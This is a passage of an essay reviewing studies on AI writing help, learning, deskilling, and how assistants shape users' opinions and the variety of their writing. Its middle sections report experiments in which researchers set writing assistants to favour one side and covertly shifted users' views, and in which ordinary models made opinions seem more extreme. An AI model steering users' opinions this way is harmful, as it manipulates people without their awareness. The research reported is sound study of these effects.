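The students with access to AI scored about 63.5% on the first test, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gap of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gap was 0.21, and chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time. The AI group's unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. Some of the first gap came from cheating, which was more common in the AI group. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted to cheating, the first gap fell to 0.15. Nobody cheated in the second week.

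Both groups spent about the same time on the assignment, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The AI group still learned more, which fits the evidence that writing is only one of several good ways to learn a subject. But each student's two essays were on the same topic, so the second one mostly shows how much the student remembered and understood about carbon capture or gene editing. A student could do well on it without having become a better writer in general.

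Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to sort the AI users by their ChatGPT logs. Most students had asked for explanations. A few had told ChatGPT to write the essay, and these students turned in better essays that day but had no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later. That is what one would expect if they had learned little, but there were only about seven of them (9% of the users). Contractor and Reyes had put 32% of users in this category in the July 2026 version of the paper. Most of the difference seems to come from how the language model separated students who delegated the essay from students who mixed delegating with asking for explanations.

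Their experiment also left out AI's main attraction for a busy student, finishing early. The students sat in a lab with little else to do, so the ones with AI worked as long as the ones without it. Contractor and Reyes say their results don't imply AI will raise learning overall, because many students use it to save time and may not spend that time studying.

The nearest thing to a test of unaided argument is an experiment with law students. Four professors at the University of Minnesota randomly assigned about 100 second- and third-year students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of a legal assignment or only as a final editor, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The students had to pull together legal materials, apply the rules they found and revise their analysis. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, discussed the results on the American Arbitration Association's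 *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The students who used AI early did better at later stages, even after they lost access to it. Legal analysis is a form of argument, so this result counts against the idea that AI help always leaves people less able to reason in writing. But someone who starts with a better grasp of the relevant law will write a better analysis of it without necessarily doing better on her next case.

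Studies of people at work are similarly mixed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults wrote an email about a business problem with or without AI. They then explained the cause of the problem without AI, as if their boss had asked in person. Contractor and Reyes report that people with less education kept some of their gains.

The economist David Autor registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, of an AI assistant that drafts and critiques patent claims. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better work when they no longer had it, but junior lawyers did not. Learning research would suggest the opposite, since beginners usually gain the most from good examples. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the assistant's wording was better than theirs.

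### Fractions, reading and code

The most worrying results come from studies of skills other than writing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people online. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

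Part of that gap came from how Liu and colleagues chose whom to count. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check without knowing any math. As a result, they kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the other group, which lost many of its weakest members. They noticed the problem and reran the experiment, this time using a test taken before anyone had AI to choose whom to count. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% (d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

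In the third experiment, people answered five reading questions from SAT practice materials, with or without AI, and then three more without help. Those who had used AI got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for those who hadn't. They skipped 8%, compared with 1%, counting any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

These people can't have lost much ability in 13 minutes, but they seem to have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, doing the work themselves feels slower and harder. The participants also had little reason to persist, because they were paid the same however many questions they got right. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so it isn't clear whether the effect would last until the next day. The explanation could plausibly apply to writing too. A student who has watched ChatGPT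 produce ten paragraphs in a few seconds may find it hard to spend twenty minutes on her own first paragraph.

Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. This doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless, because the groups may have differed from the start. People who had AI but reported not using it solved 89%. Not using it can't have taught them fractions, so they must already have been better at math or more interested. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested.

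In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 participants for correct solutions to logic puzzles. The participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with no AI, cheap AI help or expensive AI help, then alone again. All three groups got faster. The group with cheap help improved the least, but the difference was weak and not statistically significant by the usual standard. The number of times people asked for help didn't predict their improvement after Wu and colleagues accounted for starting ability and independent work. People who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking tended to improve more. Since participants chose when to ask, this is only a correlation, but it gives some support to drafting a paragraph before showing it to an AI.

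In a 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 Turkish high school students to different kinds of AI or none. Random assignment separates the effect of the help from the kind of student who asks for it. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions largely prevented this harm. The 17% difference is smaller than it may sound, because it equals 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 42nd percentile.

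AI has raised homework scores without raising exam scores in other courses too. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course in which students learned to write mathematical proofs, a strict form of written argument. The researchers gave 75 of the 153 students, chosen at random, early access to an AI system. These students scored 2.56 points higher on homework but did not do detectably better or worse on the next exam. Contractor and Reyes also cite Strömberg and colleagues, who found that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores, mostly for students who finished their homework suspiciously fast.

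Students seem to notice this themselves. In a survey for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 75% said AI had improved their assignment grades, and 61% said it had improved their exam grades.

One of the largest losses was in programming. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had 52 mostly junior software engineers write code with programming tools that were new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the code on request. On a quiz a few minutes later, the people with AI averaged 50%, and the people who had coded by hand averaged 67% (d = −0.74). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers think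 this taught them how to find errors.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six types. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two people who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are too small to establish much, and people again chose their own approach. But the two who scored 86% are interesting because they understood the code even though the AI wrote all of it.

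### Ideas that stay alike

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports two randomized experiments on creativity, one on coming up with many ideas and one on finding the single answer that fits. AI help improved people's work while they had it, but may have made them less creative afterward.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024; a different Liu) followed 61 Chinese college students for longer in *When ChatGPT is gone*. They had some of the students use ChatGPT for creative tasks for seven days while the rest worked alone, then contacted them all again 30 days later. Students were more creative with ChatGPT, but the advantage disappeared once they lost it, while their ideas remained more similar to one another's. Each group had only about 30 students, so the study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. If it is right, a student might return to her usual level of creativity after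 a month with ChatGPT but keep some of its habits of thought.

### Months and years

Almost all of these studies are too short to show deskilling, because people don't lose an established skill in half an hour. Two longer studies give some cause for concern. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who could use ChatGPT freely while studying did worse than others on a test weeks later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed claims with an AI to judge whether the claims were true. They were more accurate with its help, but their accuracy before getting help didn't improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it fell from week to week.

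Surveys cover more time but have a more basic weakness. Michael Gerlich's widely covered *AI Tools in Society* (2025) reported that people who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities how much they trusted and used AI in their coursework, and how they approached their studies. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation above average reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection on their own understanding, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to know why things work.

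Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle," in which AI use weakens these habits and the weaker habits lead to more AI use. But they surveyed everyone only once, and they acknowledge that this shows associations, not causes. A student who never cared why a formula works may be more likely to let AI apply it for her. Gerlich's result has the same problem, and age complicates it further, because younger people used AI more and scored lower.

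Records of students' work can replace self-reports of AI use, but they don't show whether AI use caused lower scores. *Argus* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of AI use in homework from a large course. Students with the fewest signs averaged 73.6% on exams, and students with the most averaged 42.5%. In spring 2026, the correlation between signs of AI use and midterm scores was about −0.52. Some of the low-scoring students probably did badly because AI had done their homework, but others probably gave their homework to AI because they already didn't understand the material.

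*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS, a math program that more than four million students use each year. It compares two kinds of problems instead of comparing heavy AI users with light ones. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. That is much harder with a problem that makes her read a graph and move things around on the screen. If AI changed how students learn, it should have affected the word problems more.

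After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over 11 quarters, this relative time fell by 26.9% for college students, 31.3% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, with no clear change in fifth grade. Students took as long as before on supervised placement tests, so they hadn't simply become faster.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at questions that the placement test had inserted at random. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower the share of students answering a question correctly from 60% to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the fall in odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

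Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why scores moved in opposite directions. That is convincing for the unsupervised tests, where students could ask a chatbot. But the supervised scores could have fallen for another reason, such as students reading less well after the pandemic, which would hurt them on word problems more than on graphs. The researchers found no sign that scores on word problems were already slipping before ChatGPT, which counts against this, though they had only about two years of earlier data. They also couldn't see who used AI, and they measured study time and test scores in different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a skill has suffered across a large population.

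Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of writing, or a trial in which students write with AI for weeks and then have to argue a new question alone. The closest studies are much shorter. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) covers one week of classroom use of a tool for planning arguments and measures only short-term results. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) took the AI away but tested students on a task immediately afterward, and it cautions that this doesn't show lasting transfer. *Moving Beyond Review* (2026) included a delayed test of reflective writing, but the minimum length was 75 words, which a student can write about an experience without having to sustain an argument.

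### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what the people without AI were doing. The table shows how far AI users scored above (+) or below (−) them on a test taken without AI, in standard deviations.

| Study | Unaided test | Gap | What people did without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, Study 2 | Rewriting a cover letter | +0.38 | Rewrote one letter in about four minutes |
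| Contractor and Reyes | Quiz on a new topic | +0.28 | Read, searched and wrote for as long as the AI users |
| Bastani and colleagues | Math exam | −0.19 | Solved the practice problems themselves |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | −0.20 | Solved 11 problems and saw the solution after each mistake |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading questions | −0.42 | Answered five questions themselves |
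| Anthropic | Quiz on new programming tools | −0.74 | Wrote the code and fixed their own errors |

AI can only take away learning that would otherwise have happened. People who solve fraction problems and see their mistakes corrected get better at fractions, so those who copy the answers fall behind. People who rewrite one cover letter alone learn almost nothing, so Lira's AI users had little to lose. A student likewise loses little if writing the essay alone would have taught her nothing.

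The results also depend on how much a finished answer reveals about the way to reach it. A cover letter with short paragraphs shows the reader what short paragraphs look like. But the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2, which doesn't show a student that the first step is to turn 1/3 into 2/6. Lira and colleagues make the same point when they warn that their result may not carry over to math and programming.

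Contractor and Reyes describe how the same program can both help and harm learning. In their model, a student divides her effort between research and writing. If AI explains things to her, she gets more out of her research. If it can also write the essay, her own work no longer makes the essay better, so she has less reason to do either. A class will contain some students whom AI helps and some whom it harms, and the average effect depends on the mix. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found that AI raised learning by 0.19 standard deviations on average. But many of those experiments used programs designed to teach, so the average probably overstates the benefit for a student using an ordinary chatbot alone.

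Like a cover letter, an argumentative essay has a form that students can learn from an example. A student who reads ChatGPT's essay in favor of free buses can see where to put the strongest objection and how to begin a paragraph, and she may well do the same in her next essay. But an essay also takes reasoning, as a fraction problem does, and she can't see the sentence about drivers that a writer would have had to write, doubt and delete to find a better argument. AI should therefore be better at teaching her the form of an essay than the reasoning behind it, and researchers who grade only the form of her next essay could easily conclude that she had lost nothing.

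## Does a loss matter if the tool is always there?

Even if a student who writes with AI for ten years ends up unable to draft a good argument alone, as some teachers fear, she may be able to live with the loss. She will have an AI writing assistant on her phone whenever she needs an argument, just as adults in China who can't write the Chinese word for "toad" by hand can type it whenever they need to.

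### The case for accepting it

AI can already write better than many of the people who use it. When Contractor and Reyes let students use AI for an essay, the essays scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, though they weren't noticeably longer or more varied in vocabulary. Hossain cites an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by about 37% and improved the results.

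People often think AI expresses their opinions better than their own writing does. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. An AI model then wrote another paragraph on each proposal from the person's rating of it, their notes or their finished paragraph, and the person could edit the AI paragraph freely. People preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases, even though they had already written their own and choosing the AI's saved them no work. In about half of those cases, they said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better.

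The weakest writers have the most to gain from AI. Raters who didn't know which paragraphs came from AI scored the writers' confidence on a 100-point scale. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs scored 18 points higher with AI, while those who already seemed confident gained only about three. The odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high for the AI paragraphs.

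A nurse who moved to the country last year might want to complain to the town council about a canceled bus route. She knows what is wrong with the decision, but a clerk may take her less seriously because of her grammar. AI removes that disadvantage, and it can do the same for someone with dyslexia. It would be unfair to tell her to write the letter alone because it would be good for her reasoning, since she has already done the reasoning in her own language.

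The tool isn't always available. People have to argue without it in meetings and job interviews, and the company that makes it can raise the price or change the model. Most people could put up with that, but the harder problems would remain even if everyone had a perfectly reliable assistant for life.

### Checking what one couldn't have written

Someone still has to decide whether an AI's draft is good enough to sign. Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which warned that operators who only watch a machine lose practice, also described this problem in automated factories. A company installs an automatic system because it controls the process better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task," because an operator whose judgment wasn't good enough to run the process has no obvious way of telling which of the system's decisions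 are wrong.

Paying closer attention doesn't solve the problem, because experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Some companies made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practice. Better AI could likewise give people less practice at catching mistakes because it makes fewer of them.

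Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work every week to describe tasks they had used it for. The workers said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 examples. Each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of thinking critically, equivalent to a drop from a 75% chance to about 60%. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds.

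All of this is self-reported. Because thinking is hard to observe, Lee and colleagues asked workers about its outward signs, but they acknowledge that some may have confused spending less effort with thinking less critically. They surveyed everyone once, so they can't show that trust in AI causes people to check less. Some of the trust may also be deserved, as it is when people don't redo a calculator's sums, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure how often the AI was right.

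The workers' own accounts are more worrying than the averages. Fifty-eight described trouble checking the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject, and seventy-two described trouble improving them. One woman's colleagues criticized a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, and she still wasn't sure how she could have made it better.

A defender of AI can reply that people often judge things they couldn't make. Diners know when soup is too salty, and jurors weigh arguments they couldn't have written. Lee and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft Research, report in their survey that people check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. One pharmacist double-checked a professional document because errors might have led to her suspension. But the researchers argue that someone who thinks critically only when the stakes are high may be out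 of practice by then.

The reply is stronger for some mistakes than for others. The student who wanted free buses could have caught her false claim about drivers as easily in ChatGPT's draft as in her own, and knowing how people in her town get around would have helped her more than practice at drafting. But omissions are much harder to notice. She considered free passes for people with little money only because she had rebuilt her argument around poverty, and a smooth essay about traffic would have given her no reason to think of such passes.

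She could ask a second AI program what is missing. That works well for facts and gaps in logic, and AI will probably get better at finding both. But it doesn't tell her whether she would rather have free buses or free passes, because the answer depends on what she cares about.

### Whose opinion ends up on the page

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favor one side. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good for society. An assistant that criticized social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

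The assistants also affected what people said they believed. Afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22).

Laziness explains only part of this. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and only 11.5% of their sentences came entirely from the assistant. The effect on their posts was larger among people who rushed, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes (d = 0.34). Even when the assistant's suggestions opposed their views, only 30% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced.

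*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people. In the first, on standardized testing, people's opinions moved nearly half a point toward the assistant's on a five-point scale, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words. The second covered subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, on which the researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier. They warned some people, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased, but "nothing helped," according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

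Mostly the same team ran the 2023 and 2026 experiments, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The researchers also measured opinions only shortly after people wrote, and a shift like this could fade within a week.

A change of opinion isn't necessarily a problem, since a good argument for standardized tests should make a reasonable person a little more favorable to them. But when the researchers gave some people the assistant's arguments as a list to read before writing, their opinions moved less than those of people who wrote with its suggestions. The arguments alone therefore don't explain the shift, and some of it seems to come from writing with the suggestions. This should trouble anyone who believes that people work out what they think by writing, because it implies that whoever supplies the sentences also helps to form the opinion.

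*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked at how this happens. The researchers replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them, asked what they had been thinking, and analyzed the records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging a suggestion before they had finished their own thought, then developed the suggested idea themselves. A topic was more likely to appear in people's essays if they had seen suggestions about it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always delete what they didn't like.

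Researchers set these assistants to push a view, such as praise for social media, but ordinary assistants also change how writers come across. Röttger and colleagues found this with ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. On a 100-point scale, the AI paragraphs made people's political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme and made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they edited its paragraphs only 23% of the time. Warning them about this effect didn't make them edit more.

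Abdulhai and colleagues found roughly the opposite. People who had a chatbot generate much of their essay on money and happiness were more likely to end up neutral. Both results could be right, because Röttger's models received each writer's opinion and argued it more strongly, whereas a chatbot given little more than a question may produce a balanced answer. If so, AI would make people with firm opinions sound firmer and would not move undecided people toward either side.

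These shifts are modest, and newspapers and friends influence people too. But friends disagree with one another, while hundreds of millions of people get writing help from a few similar programs.

### Better essays that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some people story ideas from an AI before they wrote a short story. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from doing something that leaves the group worse off.

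AI writing alone produces even less variety. Hossain describes studies by Moon and colleagues of 2,200 college admissions essays, which found that human writing added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as GPT-4's writing did. Changing the prompts and settings didn't close the gap. The loss is smaller when a person only gets help from AI, but in Röttger's study, where writers could edit everything, readers still saw less variety in the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident the writer seemed.

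Having the tool may improve the writing only a little. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 247 people each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had a chatbot that gave short suggestions, and some had two chatbots with different roles. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. On a five-point scale, essays written with one chatbot scored 0.33 points higher than essays written alone, and essays written with two scored 0.23 points higher.

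Kumar and colleagues then used software to score how similar the ideas in the essays were. The average score was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one chatbot and 0.737 with two. One chatbot therefore made people's ideas slightly more alike, but two had almost no effect. The difference between one chatbot and two could be due to chance, and people with two were more likely to feel overwhelmed. Even so, the result suggests that a better design could avoid much of the problem.

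*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarizes an older experiment with a similar result, in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one trained further on human feedback. Only the model trained on feedback made the essays significantly more alike, so the sameness may come partly from how companies train these models.

Sameness does no harm in most writing. An email about a dentist appointment doesn't need to be original, and someone reading one essay on free buses doesn't care whether a thousand others resemble it. Sameness matters when someone reads many texts to find out what people think. Suppose a town council asks residents about free buses and gets 300 letters. If one woman writes that her mother has to skip dialysis when a neighbor can't drive her, the council learns how a lack of transport affects a resident.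 If an AI program turns this into a sentence about "access to essential services," and 80 other letters contain the same sentence, the council learns much less. Abdulhai and colleagues observed that AI revisions often removed people's anecdotes and examples.

### Why research communities object

Researchers depend on one another's judgments in much the same way. An earlier analysis had found that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews scored papers a full point higher, on average, than human reviews did. They also put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether other people could reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale. Reviewers who are generous or in a hurry may be more likely to use AI, so AI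 may not account for the whole gap. But reviewers who let AI write for them may also be letting it determine what counts as good research.

Mathematics is a good test of whether understanding matters when the tool is better than the person. William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real aim is to advance people's understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought they wanted a proof that people could understand, and that their unhappiness had little to do with doubts about the result.

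Teachers could say the same about essays. A teacher who assigns two pages on free buses wants them only as evidence of what the student worked out.

The best argument that the loss may not matter is that many readers need only the finished work. An engineer can use a correct theorem without knowing why it is true, and a council can act on a good report whoever wrote it. Understanding can also come later, when mathematicians study an AI's proof or a student studies an AI's essay. But that happens only if someone does the studying, and a student who has already handed in the essay has little reason to study it.

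Journals and forums mostly give a different reason for their rules, which is that a person has to answer for the text. In January 2023 *Nature* said it wouldn't accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a program can't be. It asked researchers to disclose any use of language models. *Science* banned AI-generated text that month, but by the end of the year it allowed it if authors disclosed it.

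In March 2025, moderators of LessWrong, a forum for long essays about reasoning and AI, said that pasted AI output usually wouldn't meet the forum's standards. They allowed people to use AI as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They suggested spending at least one minute on every 50 words and leaving out anything the writer hadn't verified or didn't understand.

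At that rate, a 1,000-word post takes 20 minutes, much less than most people would need to write one. The moderators were asking contributors to understand their posts, not to compose every sentence. The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can see how long a contributor spent. A good post is also still worth reading if its contributor broke the rule. But Socrates complained that a written speech can't answer questions, and a reader who asks one in the comments needs someone who can answer it.

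### Learners and people who already write well

In 1983 Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of the time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. People who learned to write before ChatGPT are in the same position as those first operators. If they find it easy to spot a weak AI draft, that is little evidence that someone who has never written an essay alone will too.

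Most of these risks are greater for learners. In Lee's survey, workers who doubted their own ability sometimes accepted the AI's output by default. In Röttger's study, the models changed weak writing the most, which is good for the nurse, who has an opinion and needs help with her English. A fourteen-year-old may not have an opinion yet, and Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm opinions may infer them from what they have just written.

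AI can also hide the problem from teachers, because a teacher who sees only fluent essays will find it hard to tell which students need help. *The Crutch or the Ceiling* compares the work of 90 secondary school students in Hong Kong who wrote in English with older or newer language models. The newer models raised the scores of weaker students and gave them a wider vocabulary, "potentially masking their true ability." One group wrote stories and the other wrote feature articles, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

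Skilled people can get worse too, as the Polish doctors may have within months. The risk is greatest for those whose job is to catch bad arguments, such as editors and judges, and small for someone who mostly writes routine emails. A skilled writer who suspects she is getting worse can draft something alone and compare it with what she wrote ten years ago, but a student who has always written with AI has no earlier unaided work to compare.

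## Ways of using AI that keep the writer thinking

A student who has always written with AI can still change how she uses it. Researchers have suggested many ways for writers to get help from AI while still doing their own thinking, and have tested some of them. The best test of what people can do after using AI involved fractions rather than writing. Most writing experiments measured only the text people produced while they had the AI.

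### Telling people what they handed over

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tried to get people to ask AI for fewer finished answers without taking the answers away. They had 704 adults in Britain practice ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones without help. During practice, most could use an AI assistant that explained the method and gave the full answer only if asked.

Some people also got a short message after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and pointed to something to check in their understanding. It didn't tell them to ask for less help.

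People who got these messages asked for the full answer on about 12% of the problems instead of 16%, and solved roughly 65% of the test problems instead of 60%. The differences look larger as odds ratios, with about half the odds of asking for a full answer (0.47) and about 1.5 times the odds of solving a test problem (1.51). People who had practiced without any AI also solved 65%, so the messages at best undid a small loss from practicing with AI.

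Both results would narrowly miss statistical significance under the usual test. Maier and colleagues used a more lenient one that looks for an effect only in the direction they had predicted. Participants were also tested minutes after practicing, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

Maier and colleagues also tried a reward. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points weren't worth any money. People offered points used the assistant less but did no better on the test. The researchers suggest that the points discouraged people from using the assistant at all, rather than helping them judge when to use it. With the messages, by contrast, about as many people as before asked for at least one full answer, but after doing so they were less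 likely to ask for another on the next problem (56% against 70%).

The assistant helped only when asked, which may have mattered as much as the messages. People who had the assistant but no messages or rewards did about as well on the test as people without AI, and fewer than 40% of them ever asked for a full answer. In the earlier fraction experiment, AI users did worse, and 61% of them had mainly asked for answers.

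Such feedback would be harder to give on writing. A fraction problem has one answer, and it is obvious when a student has asked for it. A student who asks AI to "tidy up the second paragraph" may be letting it change only the wording, or the paragraph's main point as well. A useful message might tell her that she chose each paragraph's topic but the AI chose their order, and ask her why the one on parking comes last.

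In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people wrote a professional text with AI, and some of them had panels that helped them set goals and divide up the task. Everyone then wrote a second text with AI but without the panels. The experiment can therefore show whether good habits carry over to more AI-assisted writing, but not how well people write alone.

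### When to bring the AI in

One obvious piece of advice is to write first and consult AI afterwards. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this with 393 Americans. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company in exchange for its offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had to justify their decision in an essay and had seven documents to draw on, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder.

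Some people had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, people were randomly assigned to have chatbot access for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

| When people had the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
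|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had 10 minutes did better with the chatbot from the start, while people who had 30 minutes did better if they began alone. The evidence is strong that the best time to introduce the chatbot depends on how long people have. The evidence that early access hurts people with plenty of time is weaker, because the difference between any two of the 30-minute groups could have been due to chance.

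However, what people did with the extra time supports the advice. Those who began alone had about two more arguments of their own after 30 minutes than after 10, while those who had the chatbot from the start had almost no more. People who had it for the full 30 minutes also remembered less, summarizing about two of the seven documents afterwards, compared with three for people who never had it.

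Among people given 30 minutes, those who consulted a chatbot late made as many arguments as those without one, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the late users had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot became available, and then added an average of about two arguments in favor.

Zhi and colleagues measured only the essay people wrote in that session and what they remembered of the documents, so their study can't show whether anyone became a better writer. They cite an earlier math experiment that did include a later test. A language model's explanations helped students most in that experiment if they had tried the problem themselves first. Similarly, Wu's puzzle solvers improved more if they spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help.

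### Questions in place of text

Some programs ask questions about a draft but don't write any of it. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes one from the MIT Media Lab that gives no feedback until the writer asks for it. The program then works out which reasons are supposed to support which claims. A chatbot asks about one weak link at a time, and attaches a reminder to the draft only after the writer has put the problem into her own words. It might have asked the student who wanted free buses how more riders would lead to fewer cars, which could have led her to consider new riders who used to walk.

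Hugenroth and colleagues tested the language model's logic on 100 pairs of short statements. It judged 87 correctly, so it would sometimes question a sound argument or miss a bad one. Only seven people tried the program, four of them with the chatbot. One said that it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me." Another complained that it asked about something the next sentences answered. The researchers didn't measure how good the essays were or how well anyone wrote later.

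*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a program that asks students to defend their drafts before it suggests revisions. A student chooses a critic, either a harsh academic reviewer or a confused reader, and gets two to four questions about her draft. To see a suggestion for revising it, she has to write a defense of at least 18 words that addresses the question and gives a reason. If she struggles, the program shows her the suggestion after two attempts, as long as she has made some effort. It looks for reasons partly by searching for words like "because," which a student could learn to add without giving a reason. Bi and colleagues say they haven't yet run a controlled test with students.

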